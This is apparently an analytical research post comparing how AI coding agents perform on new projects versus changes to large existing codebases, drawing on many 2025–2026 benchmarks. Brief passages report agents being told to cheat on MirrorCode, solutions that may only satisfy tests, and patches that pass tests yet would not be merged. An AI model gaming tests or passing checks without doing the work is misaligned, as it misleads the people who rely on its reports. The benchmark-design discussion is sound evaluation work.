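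Dente and colleagues also ran a smaller brownfield version. They took five existing implementations of the same site that already had the layers, a PostgreSQL database and a database library, and removed features such as comments. The agent had to read the remaining code and restore them. Only one setup, GPT-5.2 with the OpenHands agent software, completed more than half of the 20 tasks. They concluded that the difficulty was not limited to building from scratch.

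For seven setups, their figures also allow a comparison they do not make, between the share of tasks completed in existing code and the share completed from scratch under all three rules. All seven did better in existing code. GPT-5.2 with the simpler agent software, for example, completed 50% of the tasks in existing code and 25% from scratch. The tasks in existing code were smaller, since most of the site already worked, so this does not prove that brownfield work is easier. But the experiment does not support the view that existing code is a handicap in itself.

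### What existing code gives an agent

The examples in existing code may partly explain that result. An agent asked to restore comments can look at the site's code for articles, which already follows the layers and calls the database correctly. An agent starting from nothing has to get those decisions right without examples. Osmani stresses the hidden constraints in brownfield work, but also says that agents can infer quite a lot from the code alone.

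An existing system also gives the agent a reference for correct behavior. In the checkpoint job, the agent can save a run with the old code, load it with the new code on fewer chips, reassemble the pieces and compare them with the original number by number. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024), which describes a checkpoint system for large training runs, reports similar tests. Karpathy has complained about agents, but he was happy to use them to rewrite part of nanochat in Rust, a language he did not know well, because he had a Python version to compare the result with. The evaluation tool has no earlier version, so if it reports that a model got 61% of the questions right, the agent can check that only against its own reading of the answers.

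Agents also read much faster than people, so they can search parts of a repository that an engineer would not have time to read. After Meta's agents had struggled with the data pipeline, the company had more than 50 specialized agents read every file. They found more than 50 undocumented patterns that were not obvious from the code. Many constraints that cannot be seen near a change can therefore be found elsewhere in the repository, but not those that exist only in someone's memory.

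With strong checks, agents can do much of the diagnostic work that makes training systems hard to maintain. At Amazon, a coding agent ran checks designed by Wen and colleagues and traced the causes of all 61 problems, while a person approved its plans and confirmed each finding. In one case, a job on eight machines ran out of memory. The agent reproduced the error on a single machine in about three minutes and traced it to one operation in the attention code.

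Karpathy's experience changed within months. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he had let an agent work for two days on code for training a small language model, which he had already tuned by hand. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster. But according to *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*, the agent changed only one training script, each run lasted at most five minutes, and the agent used one number to decide whether to keep a change. A checkpoint system has no such number, and some of its faults appear only when a large run restarts.

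## How well do agents build software from scratch?

Agents' results on new software projects range from near-perfect to almost complete failure. At the high end, agents in 2026 rebuilt programs of tens of thousands of lines without seeing the original code. Much of the variation seems to depend on how complete the program's specification is and how easily the agent can check its work.

### Rebuilding a program without its code

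The most impressive results come from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR and released in full in June 2026. The agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program. It can run the original on any input and see the output, but it can't read the source code. It also gets the documentation, some example tests, and a tool that can run those tests on its own version any number of times. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the original code.

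One of the 25 programs is gotree, which biologists use to edit evolutionary trees. To reproduce the command that removes a species from a tree, the agent can run the original on a small tree, write code that gives the same result, and run the example tests to find cases it missed. But gotree has more than 40 commands, and the agent has to decide for itself how to organize the code behind them.

Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if the rebuilt version produces exactly the same text as the original, including error messages, on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent so that it can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. Scoring takes place in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the agent can't pass by calling it. When the developers told agents to cheat, none succeeded against the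 current version of the benchmark.

*Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the main results. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one attempt passed every test, and for four more the best attempt passed over 99%. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. It also rebuilt most of gotree, which has about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, but gotree counts as unsolved because the best versions failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks for gotree, but nobody timed a person doing it. An attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

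When the benchmark launched, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI thinks the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, succeeding only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility. Stronger models have come out since June. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and gives each attempt up to seven days, so its scores can't be compared with the launch scores.

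The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, but the passage that Clark quotes counts pkl as a success. Perhaps pkl, like gotree, fell just short of 100%. Agents had the most trouble with ruff (which checks and formats Python code), a mathematics package, and a library that verifies email senders. Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty here. One target only selects and reorders the columns of a table but is listed at 87,000 lines, probably because the count includes the larger toolkit it belongs to.

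The models may also have memorized some of the code, since the targets are open-source programs that were probably in their training data. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on others that did. Memorization therefore probably doesn't explain most of the successes, but it may have raised the scores.

Clark takes the results as evidence that agents can figure out a completely unfamiliar program on their own. That skill would also help with old code. But in MirrorCode, an agent can discover everything it needs by running a single program and reading its documentation. Running the online shop's checkout, by contrast, would not reveal the accountant's spreadsheet.

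### Nearly the same task without the tests

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) gave agents a very similar task, with very different results. The agents had to rebuild 200 open-source programs with a median length of 8,635 lines, about half the length of gotree. They could run each original program and read its documentation, but could not see the tests. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any program. The best model, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

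Each attempt could last six hours, but in 98% of attempts the agent stopped on its own. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, compared with $251 for gotree. GPT-5.4 spent 33 cents and typically wrote 96% of its code in one go.

A likely explanation is that the agents didn't know their programs were unfinished. In MirrorCode, an agent can run the example tests, see that 40 fail, and keep working. In ProgramBench, it has to think of those 40 cases before it can compare its program with the original. Every answer was available in principle, since Yang and colleagues found no test that relied on an undocumented option. So a reference program is most useful when the agent also has a good set of inputs to try on it.

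The comparison isn't controlled. ProgramBench includes some very large programs, such as the FFmpeg video toolkit and the SQLite database, and Yang and colleagues used deliberately simple agent software. An experiment that gave the same agents the same programs with and without example tests would show how much the tests contribute.

### Very large tasks that are easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that agents can complete some enormous software engineering (SWE) tasks because the results are easy to check. His argument covers tasks that are quick and cheap to check and need few new ideas. For example, Claude wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, almost entirely on its own.

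Greenblatt also ran agents on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and later had to remind the agents to keep going and to clean up their code. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program equaled or beat a large closed-source program in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. The code quality was low. Greenblatt didn't say what the projects were, so nobody else can check these judgments.

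From cases like these, he estimated that in March 2026 public models had a time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be about 4 times. He also thought that agents' horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies was 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's. If both guesses are right, agents' horizon on easily checked projects is 40 to 60 times their horizon on typical tasks inside a lab. These figures are for a 50% chance of success, and he put the horizon for 90% reliability much lower. Partly because of these results, he almost doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%.

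In Greenblatt's explanation, the agent first writes a large set of tests and then keeps improving the program against them. Bad decisions do little lasting harm, because the tests expose them and the agent can try again. Labs can also train agents more easily on tasks that are easy to check, but the Redwood Research post treats this as the smaller advantage. He thinks agents perform much worse on tasks that only the lab can check during training than on tasks they can check themselves, with a much smaller further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, the lack of tests in an old system hurts agents more than the lack of similar systems in their training.

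Greenblatt expects this way of working to be less effective for software that depends on difficult algorithms or on many machines running at once, since people can't easily build it in small steps. A lab's training code runs on thousands of chips, so it is one of the harder cases. When Greenblatt asked agents to improve something in AI research that was already well optimized, they made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their time on minor adjustments and were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. He thinks little current AI research is both easy to check and doable with few new ideas, although building well-specified internal tools often is.

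One commenter on the post replied that such tasks are also easy to split up, so a horizon of months or years is misleading. A huge team of programmers would eventually finish the project even if each spent only a few days on it. Each could pick a failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, write a fix, and use the other tests to check that nothing else had broken. The resulting code would be hard to maintain and full of mistakes wherever the tests didn't reach. If agents work this way, the longest indivisible task they can manage may be only a few days' or a week's work.

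Greenblatt accepted that this was reasonably likely, but answered that an agent with a one-week horizon of this kind could still speed up AI research a lot. He was unsure how much a lab could achieve by splitting projects up and applying far more labor to them. He added that agents are very good at picking up a complicated project as long as someone has written down where it stands. Old systems often lack such a record.

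By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to recover the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. The work suits agents because it is easy to check and to split. In many of these projects, the new code has to compile into exactly the same bytes as the original, which a computer can verify, and people can match one function at a time. Many of the games are decades old and have no public documentation for their code, so they would usually count as difficult brownfield systems. Agents can still rebuild them because the result can be checked exactly.

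### When the client hasn't said what they want

Most new projects have no original to copy. SWE-Clar, the October 2026 benchmark based on 100 Upwork jobs, is closer to ordinary commercial work because the agent first has to find out what the client wants. Li and colleagues used a language model to play the client. This model was given the complete requirements but answered only what the agent asked, and a second copy of it checked each answer before the agent saw it. The agent chose when to stop asking questions and then wrote the software without further help. A job counted as complete only if the software passed every acceptance test.

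GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the jobs, Claude Opus 5 completed 63%, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 60%. The lowest-scoring of the nine models, GLM-5.3 Flash, completed 39%. Many of the failures were partial. Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements, which implies that it missed about a third of the requirements in the jobs it failed. Astra cost an average of $5.39 per job, while the original clients had each paid at least $4,000.

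For two of the cheaper models, Li and colleagues also varied how much the agent knew about the same 100 jobs.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The client's first request and the starting files | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus answers to its own questions | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Luna costs about ten cents a job, yet with complete requirements it did at least as well as Astra did after asking questions. The figures in the top row are probably too low, because the tests depend on details that agents often had to get from the client, such as how to start the program and what form its output should take. But the gap between the second and third rows is 26 points for Luna and 32 for GLM-5.3 Flash.

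Agents tended to stop asking questions too soon. When they ended the conversation, the client had fully revealed only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. Letting agents ask more questions while they coded made the results worse, with Luna's score falling from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's newer answers. The scores may also have fallen because an answer that arrives halfway through can require the agent to change code it has already written, so that within hours a new project starts to resemble work on an existing codebase.

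SWE-Clar is easier than freelancing in some ways. Li and colleagues left out design work that couldn't be checked with tests, and replaced clients' accounts and live systems with local versions. Some jobs also came with a starter project that ran but met none of the requirements. Astra's lead deserves some caution because Astra helped construct the tasks and write the acceptance tests. Two people with industry experience then checked the tasks for consistency.

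### How much does newness help?

All the software in these benchmarks was new, so newness can't explain why the results vary so much. SWE-Clar provides the clearest evidence that the information given to agents matters, because it changed that information while keeping the jobs and models the same. The benefit of a good verifier is harder to measure. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks in MirrorCode and none in ProgramBench, but the two benchmarks differ in more than their tests.

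Building from scratch probably does help agents in at least one way, because they can choose a structure that suits them. Yang and colleagues compared the rebuilt programs that passed at least 75% of the tests with the originals. The agents' versions had a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and 60% of them had only one to three code files. An agent changing a lab's training system has to work within a structure that other people chose. Letting agents choose the structure may still cause trouble later if their code becomes harder to change as it grows. None of the three benchmarks scores code quality, so a program can succeed on all of them without being good enough to merge.

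MirrorCode scores are therefore not typical of greenfield work, and they don't imply that agents will score lower on anything old. If a lab wants to rewrite an old data loader in a faster language, the existing loader serves as a reference program, like the ones MirrorCode provides. An evaluation of an ability that nobody has measured before has no such reference, and the researcher may not have written down all of its requirements. Building one is more like the tasks in SWE-Clar, where the best agent failed a third of the time.

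## How well do agents change large existing codebases?

The best agents now complete nearly every task on the best-known test of small fixes to public code. The highest published scores are below 50% on most tests with larger changes, briefer instructions or stricter standards. Tests on existing code use different tasks from tests on new projects, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of existing code.

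### How a past change becomes a test

Most benchmarks of this kind start with a change that people made to a real project. The benchmark's makers restore the repository to its state just before the change and tell the agent what the change should achieve. The agent then has to produce the change, and hidden tests or reviewers check the result.

One such task comes from Django, a web framework that accepted new usernames ending in a line break. The developers fixed this by changing how two regular expressions match the end of a name. The agent gets the bug report and the old code, and the benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the agent's version. The first group, which might include a test that tries a username ending in a line break, failed on the old code and should now pass. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass unless the agent has broken something else.

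A project's history supplies the task, a solution and the tests, so building a benchmark from it takes little work. But every task is then a change that somebody has already managed to make, usually in public code with good tests, so the benchmark mostly measures the effects of a codebase's size and age. A module that engineers have learned to leave alone never becomes a task, because its history contains no successful change.

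### SWE-bench and its flaws

SWE-bench made this method standard in 2023, with tasks from 12 Python repositories. Some of its tests rejected correct fixes, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists 455 of the 500 tasks as taking a person less than an hour. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97.0% of all 500, at an average of $1.29 and less than ten minutes each, and Vals AI stopped testing new models on the benchmark. Opus 5 solved 90% of the 42 tasks that take a person one to four hours, up from 40% for Opus 4.5.

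The score is suspiciously high for a benchmark with so many flawed tasks, so it may not show that agents have mastered small fixes in old public code. Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which means at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. In one task, the tests looked for a new function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned. Another task described one problem but tested for three.

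OpenAI judged these 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for a person. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in the whole benchmark, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have been good at guessing what the original developers had done, but it may also have memorized some of the solutions. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only the identifier of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the description and the fix.

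The best score on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 but withdrew that recommendation in July after judging almost 30% of the tasks broken, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. In one task, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two. Faults like this are hard to avoid when tests come from a project's history, because the developers wrote them to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for every other correct way of making it.

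### Features, releases and months of maintenance

Other benchmarks require much larger changes. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) requires agents to write whole features. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham et al., 2025) requires them to move a project from one release to the next, and *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) involves months of development carried out over many rounds.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Size of the human solution |
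|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Resolve one reported issue | 33 lines in 2 files, on average |
| FeatureBench | Write a feature | 790 lines in 16 files, on average |
| SWE-EVO | Make all the changes in a new release | 611 lines in 21 files, on average |
| SWE-CI | Reach a version that is 233 days newer, on average | At least 500 lines |

Zhou and colleagues created each task by running a feature's tests, recording which functions the tests used, and removing the functions that the project's other features didn't need. After the removal, the rest of the project still had to pass its own tests. They couldn't just undo a single commit (a saved change), because developers often build a feature over many commits. Each task gives the agent the exact names and inputs of the functions it must write, which avoids the "get_annotation" problem. Most of the 200 tasks take place in an existing repository,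 and in the others the agent writes a feature without the surrounding code.

When FeatureBench came out in February 2026, GPT-5.1-Codex completed 12.5% of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11.0%. Zhou and colleagues found that on the repositories FeatureBench shares with SWE-bench, Opus 4.5 completed 5.2% of the FeatureBench tasks, although it scored 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Because the repositories are shared, unfamiliarity with the projects can't explain a gap that large. The size of the changes probably explains much of it, and memorized SWE-bench solutions may explain some of the rest.

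Scores have risen since then. LiberCoders' *FeatureBench* project page gives results from May 2026 on a random subset of 30 tasks. Opus 4.7 completed 14 of them (46.7%), up from six for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.5 completed eight. Much stronger models have come out since May.

The most useful result is that agents solved far more tasks when they were shown the tests. On the same 30 tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex went from solving 20% to 63.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 10% to 60%. Some of the extra solutions may do little more than satisfy the tests, but the size of the gain suggests that these agents could write most of the code and often didn't know what was still wrong with it. Agents also did much better on new projects when they had tests to run.

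#### Moving to the next release

SWE-EVO has 48 tasks from seven Python projects. The agent receives the notes for the next release, along with any discussions they link to. GPT-5.2 completed 22.9% of the tasks, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-EVO paper gives GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result, but its full results include a higher score from GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model. GLM-4.7 completed 19 tasks (39.6%) with an agent program called SWE-agent but only 2 (4.2%) with another, OpenHands, so a low score in one setup is weak evidence about what a model can do. The sample is also small, and the paper puts the 95% interval for a score of 25% at 15% to 39%.

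A new release usually combines many changes. The tasks that no setup completed averaged about 15 linked pull requests, compared with fewer than two for the easiest tasks. An agent fails the whole task if it fails a single test. If it had a 90% chance of getting each of 15 changes right, independently of the others, it would complete only 21% of such releases. An agent could therefore score low on SWE-EVO while doing most of the individual changes well. Success on individual changes matters more for a lab that can review and merge them one at a time.

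#### Maintaining code over many rounds

Chen and colleagues designed the SWE-CI benchmark to test whether agents' early decisions cause trouble later. It began with 100 tasks from 68 repositories, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a later release with 226 tasks. In each round, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. The benchmark then reruns the tests. This repeats for up to 20 rounds.

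Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of the tasks. But the instructions forbade both agents to run tests, so the experiment shows only that agents often damage working code when they can't check it. An agent that ran the tests after each edit, as agents normally do, would catch many of these mistakes before handing over its work. Chen and colleagues also don't report how often the original developers broke tests while making the same changes.

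Their comparison of code quality depends less on that restriction. For tasks the agents completed, Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the developers' on an index of maintainability that penalizes tangled logic. All 20 models did worse than the developers, although 15 did better on surface conventions such as line length and naming. The agents also changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues think the developers' extra lines went into structure that made later changes easier.

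Newer models still have trouble when changes accumulate. Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, publishes a benchmark that tracks code quality across 196 checkpoints in 36 problems. Under the strictest scoring, GPT-6 Astra solved 16.3% of the checkpoints and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14.3%. When only core behavior was counted, Astra solved 69.4%.

#### Large changes and large codebases

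SWE-EVO tests large changes, but its projects average only 78,000 lines and the largest has 272,000, well below the 500,000 lines that forecasters in 2025 treated as a milestone. Sourcegraph's *CodeScaleBench* tests agents on codebases with millions of lines. Sourcegraph concludes that agents struggle most with finding and understanding the relevant code, and that they do far better with good code search.

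Sourcegraph sells code search, and its summary supports these conclusions but gives no scores. The small Jenkins experiment suggested the opposite, because telling the model which files to change barely helped, but it covered only ordinary bug fixes. Search may matter more when a change affects several repositories, as in some of Sourcegraph's tasks.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches (sets of edits to existing code) written by agents. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

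Maintainers don't always agree about what to accept, so METR also had them review 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the highest rate an agent could reasonably reach, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%. The agents' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below their rate of passing the tests before this adjustment, and 24 points below after it. Roughly half of the patches that passed would not have been merged.

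Some rejections concerned style or a project's conventions. In other cases, the maintainers said the patch broke other code or didn't fix the problem, even though it had passed the tests. The human versions of these changes averaged only about 17 lines, in projects with extensive tests, so an agent had few chances to make a mistake that went unnoticed.

The study doesn't show that agents are unable to write acceptable code, because each agent had a single attempt, while a developer would normally revise a change after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it included only models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1,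 so the gap could have been growing or shrinking.

More recent benchmarks include some of this judgment in their scores. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) published results for Senior SWE-Bench, which reports a "tasteful" solve rate. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first with 34.7%. All three had scored at least 95% on SWE-bench Verified.

### FrontierCode and its blocking criteria

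FrontierCode is the most detailed attempt to measure whether maintainers would accept agents' work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for 36 repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The benchmark belongs to Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin.

Lu and colleagues call a change mergeable if it works, has good tests, stays within the scope of the request, and follows the project's style and standards. Each repository's maintainer turned these requirements into specific criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning the maintainer would reject a change that failed any of them. Automated tests check some of the criteria, and graders use a written rubric for others.

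Suppose a task is to make an online shop load its orders faster, and one blocker is that old orders must still load correctly. Lesser criteria might include clear names and a useful new test. An agent that chooses confusing names loses part of the score, but one that stops old orders from loading gets zero, however good the rest of its code is. FrontierCode averages the results of five attempts at each task. An agent that scores 45% must therefore have cleared every blocker in at least 45% of its attempts, because no attempt can earn more than full marks.

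FrontierCode's task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so agents have to work out more for themselves, though they do get the project's written guidelines on testing and style. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In version 1.1, an attempt scores zero if the agent looks up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

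#### What changed in version 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, has harder tasks and a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. On version 1.1, they scored 54.6% and 53.3%.

One might take the drop as evidence that agents do worse in larger codebases. But the codebases grew by only 25%, and Cognition changed several other things at the same time:

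- The reference solutions modify 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1.
- The tasks come from 55% more repositories and now include security fixes and performance improvements.
- The tasks have 43% more blocking criteria.

The extra blockers alone could lower an agent's score substantially. If the agent clears each blocker independently with the same probability, and its score is the chance of clearing all of them, then 43% more blockers would change a score of *p* to *p* to the power 1.43. Opus 5.5's score would fall from 0.546 to 0.42.

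| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Expected from extra blockers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 41% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 35% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 31% |

The extra blockers are enough to explain the whole drop for the two leading models. The other three models' scores fell further than this calculation predicts, so something else in the new version probably hurt them, such as the larger changes or the new kinds of task. The calculation is crude, because scores aren't quite pass rates and some criteria are harder than others. Still, the drop isn't good evidence that a larger codebase made the work harder for the best models.

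Version 2.0 also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers requirements that the instructions omit but an agent can infer from the request and the code. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a similar part, and a thorough agent will fix both. This comes close to testing hidden constraints, but a fair benchmark can only include constraints that the agent can discover. That excludes the ones that exist only in an engineer's memory, and those may cause the most trouble in a lab.

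A score of 100% is also the wrong standard for comparison, because some of the original developers would presumably have failed these tasks too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle cases that the original had missed. In one case, an agent helping with the review found a security hole in the project's own code. Cognition doesn't report a score for people.

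Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has a commercial interest in FrontierCode's results because it benefits if customers think that a good model isn't enough by itself. It introduces the benchmark by saying that its experience with Devin suggests agentic software engineering is "far from solved". Its claim that FrontierCode misjudges far fewer solutions than rival benchmarks also comes from its own analysis. However, outside maintainers wrote the criteria, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest scores.

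### Private company code

All the benchmarks so far use mostly public code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private production code licensed from companies, including an events app with more than 200,000 users and a financial service that has processed more than 100,000 bank statements. Neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet, so a model is much less likely to have memorized them.

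One task is to repair a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some rely on an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Some customers are exempt regardless of the business's tax setup. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report the problem and still issue the invoice. Once a customer has paid, the program must send a record of the sale to the tax service under the same invoice number. The agent gets these requirements in one paragraph and has to work out from the code how each part works.

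Of the eight systems, Fable 5.1 with Claude Code did best, completing 38.8% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra with Codex completed 33.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol did worst, completing 16.2%.

Specific Labs scored 640 attempts, but these came from eight systems trying the same ten tasks eight times each. Repeated attempts show how consistent an agent is on those tasks but are little evidence of how it would do on others. If the leading system's 80 attempts had been at 80 different tasks, the 95% interval around its score would run from about 29% to 50%. If a system instead completed each task either every time or never, it would have only ten independent results, and the interval for completing four of the ten would run from about 17% to 69%. The actual uncertainty is probably somewhere between these two cases.

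A few tasks might have a large effect on the lower rankings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15 points below Gemini 3.8 Flash on Real-SWE, although it had scored 96.2% to Gemini's 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The 15-point gap is only 12 attempts out of 80, and two tasks that suit Gemini better could account for all of them. Perhaps private code also requires different skills, or Sol's results on public code depended more on memory.

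Specific Labs also has an interest in the outcome. It pays for access to private code, and low scores help show that such code is worth paying for. Even if the scores are accurate, they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the code being private. The billing task also involves brief instructions, several outside services and complicated business rules, any of which could make an agent fail in a public repository. Separating these causes would require giving agents similar tasks in public and private code, with equally clear instructions and equally good tests.

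## Does the gap remain when tasks are comparable?

GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the jobs in SWE-Clar, which involve new software, but only 33.8% of its attempts in Real-SWE, which involve changes to private company code. This 33-point gap in favor of greenfield work fits the bottleneck claim's second premise, but it could exist even if the age of the code made no difference. The two benchmarks may also differ in how long their tasks take people, how well the agent can check its work, how strict the grading is, how complete the instructions are, and how much similar code the model saw in training. Any one of these differences could produce a gap that large.

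### Five other ways to get the same gap

| Difference | What would be enough to produce the gap |
|---|---|
| Human time | The tasks in existing code take people four times as long, and each doubling of length halves the agent's odds of success. |
| Strictness of grading | The tasks in existing code have 2.7 times as many requirements, the agent must meet all of them, and its failures are independent. |
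| Verifier | The agent can check its work well only on the new software. On FeatureBench, seeing the tests raised GPT-5.1-Codex's score from 20% to 63%. |
| Instructions | The agent can question the client only on the new software. In SWE-Clar, GLM-5.3 Flash scored 34 points lower when it couldn't ask anything. |
| Exposure in training | Familiarity with similar public programs lets the agent complete half of the new jobs it would otherwise fail. |

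The figure for human time comes from Astra's odds of success, which were about 2 to 1 in SWE-Clar and 1 to 2 in Real-SWE. Halving the first odds twice gives the second, so two doublings of task length are enough to account for the difference.

These are only possibilities, and some of the differences between the tasks may instead make the gap look smaller than it is. SWE-Clar uses expensive freelance jobs, so its new software may well have taken people longer to build than the changes in Real-SWE. If so, Astra did better on the longer tasks, and comparing tasks of similar length would show a gap of more than 33 points.

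Exposure during training may matter less than the other four factors. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared tasks from before and after the models' training cutoffs and found no consistent difference in success. This is evidence that memorized solutions don't explain the models' success, but a model may still benefit from having seen earlier versions of the same project.

Benchmarks with the same label may not be comparable. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) measured 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks on three properties: how widely a change spreads through the repository, how much it adds compared with what it removes, and how central the affected code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three. FeatBench and FeatureBench are both described as tests of adding new features to existing code. But FeatBench includes only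 changes inside existing functions, while in FeatureBench the agent has to restore code that the benchmark's makers removed. An agent could be good at one and poor at the other, and both scores would count as brownfield results.

### Tests that include both kinds of work

A few studies give the same agents both greenfield and brownfield work. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) tested 13 agents with the same tools and scoring rules. Each task has 5 to 15 rounds of requests, and the agent has to keep the results of earlier rounds working. In 13 of the tasks, the agent mainly builds up a system, while in five others it must move a legacy system to a new style of implementation without breaking compatibility.

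The 13 agents averaged 25% on construction and 23% on migration, with seven doing better at construction and six at migration. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.8% on construction and 32.3% on migration, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.4% and 47.9%. Testing only Opus 4.7 would therefore have shown a large gap that mostly disappears when the other agents are included. Five migration tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the construction tasks aren't purely greenfield, since the agent is soon working on code from earlier rounds.

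Scores on the same benchmark depend heavily on the scoring rules. In the main score, an agent continues from its own code and gets no credit after its first failure. Shen and colleagues also gave agents a correct version of all earlier work before each round. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher that way, even though the main score allowed them four attempts.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports a 26.2-point gap in how well an agent followed a project's written rules between restructuring an existing component and building a new dashboard. The paper states that this does not show that modifying code is harder than writing it, because the two tasks also differed in subject, number of files and the patterns in the code. With only one task of each kind, the comparison can't show which difference caused the gap.

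Shayanfar and colleagues came closer to supporting the premise. They ran six combinations of model and agent software on their tasks, all of which involved existing code. Failed attempts more often involved changes that mixed adding and removing code, widely spread changes, and code that many other parts of the program use than successful attempts did. We'd expect this if agents find it harder to alter existing behavior than to add something beside it. But the tasks came from different projects with different instructions, and the study did not adjust for those differences.

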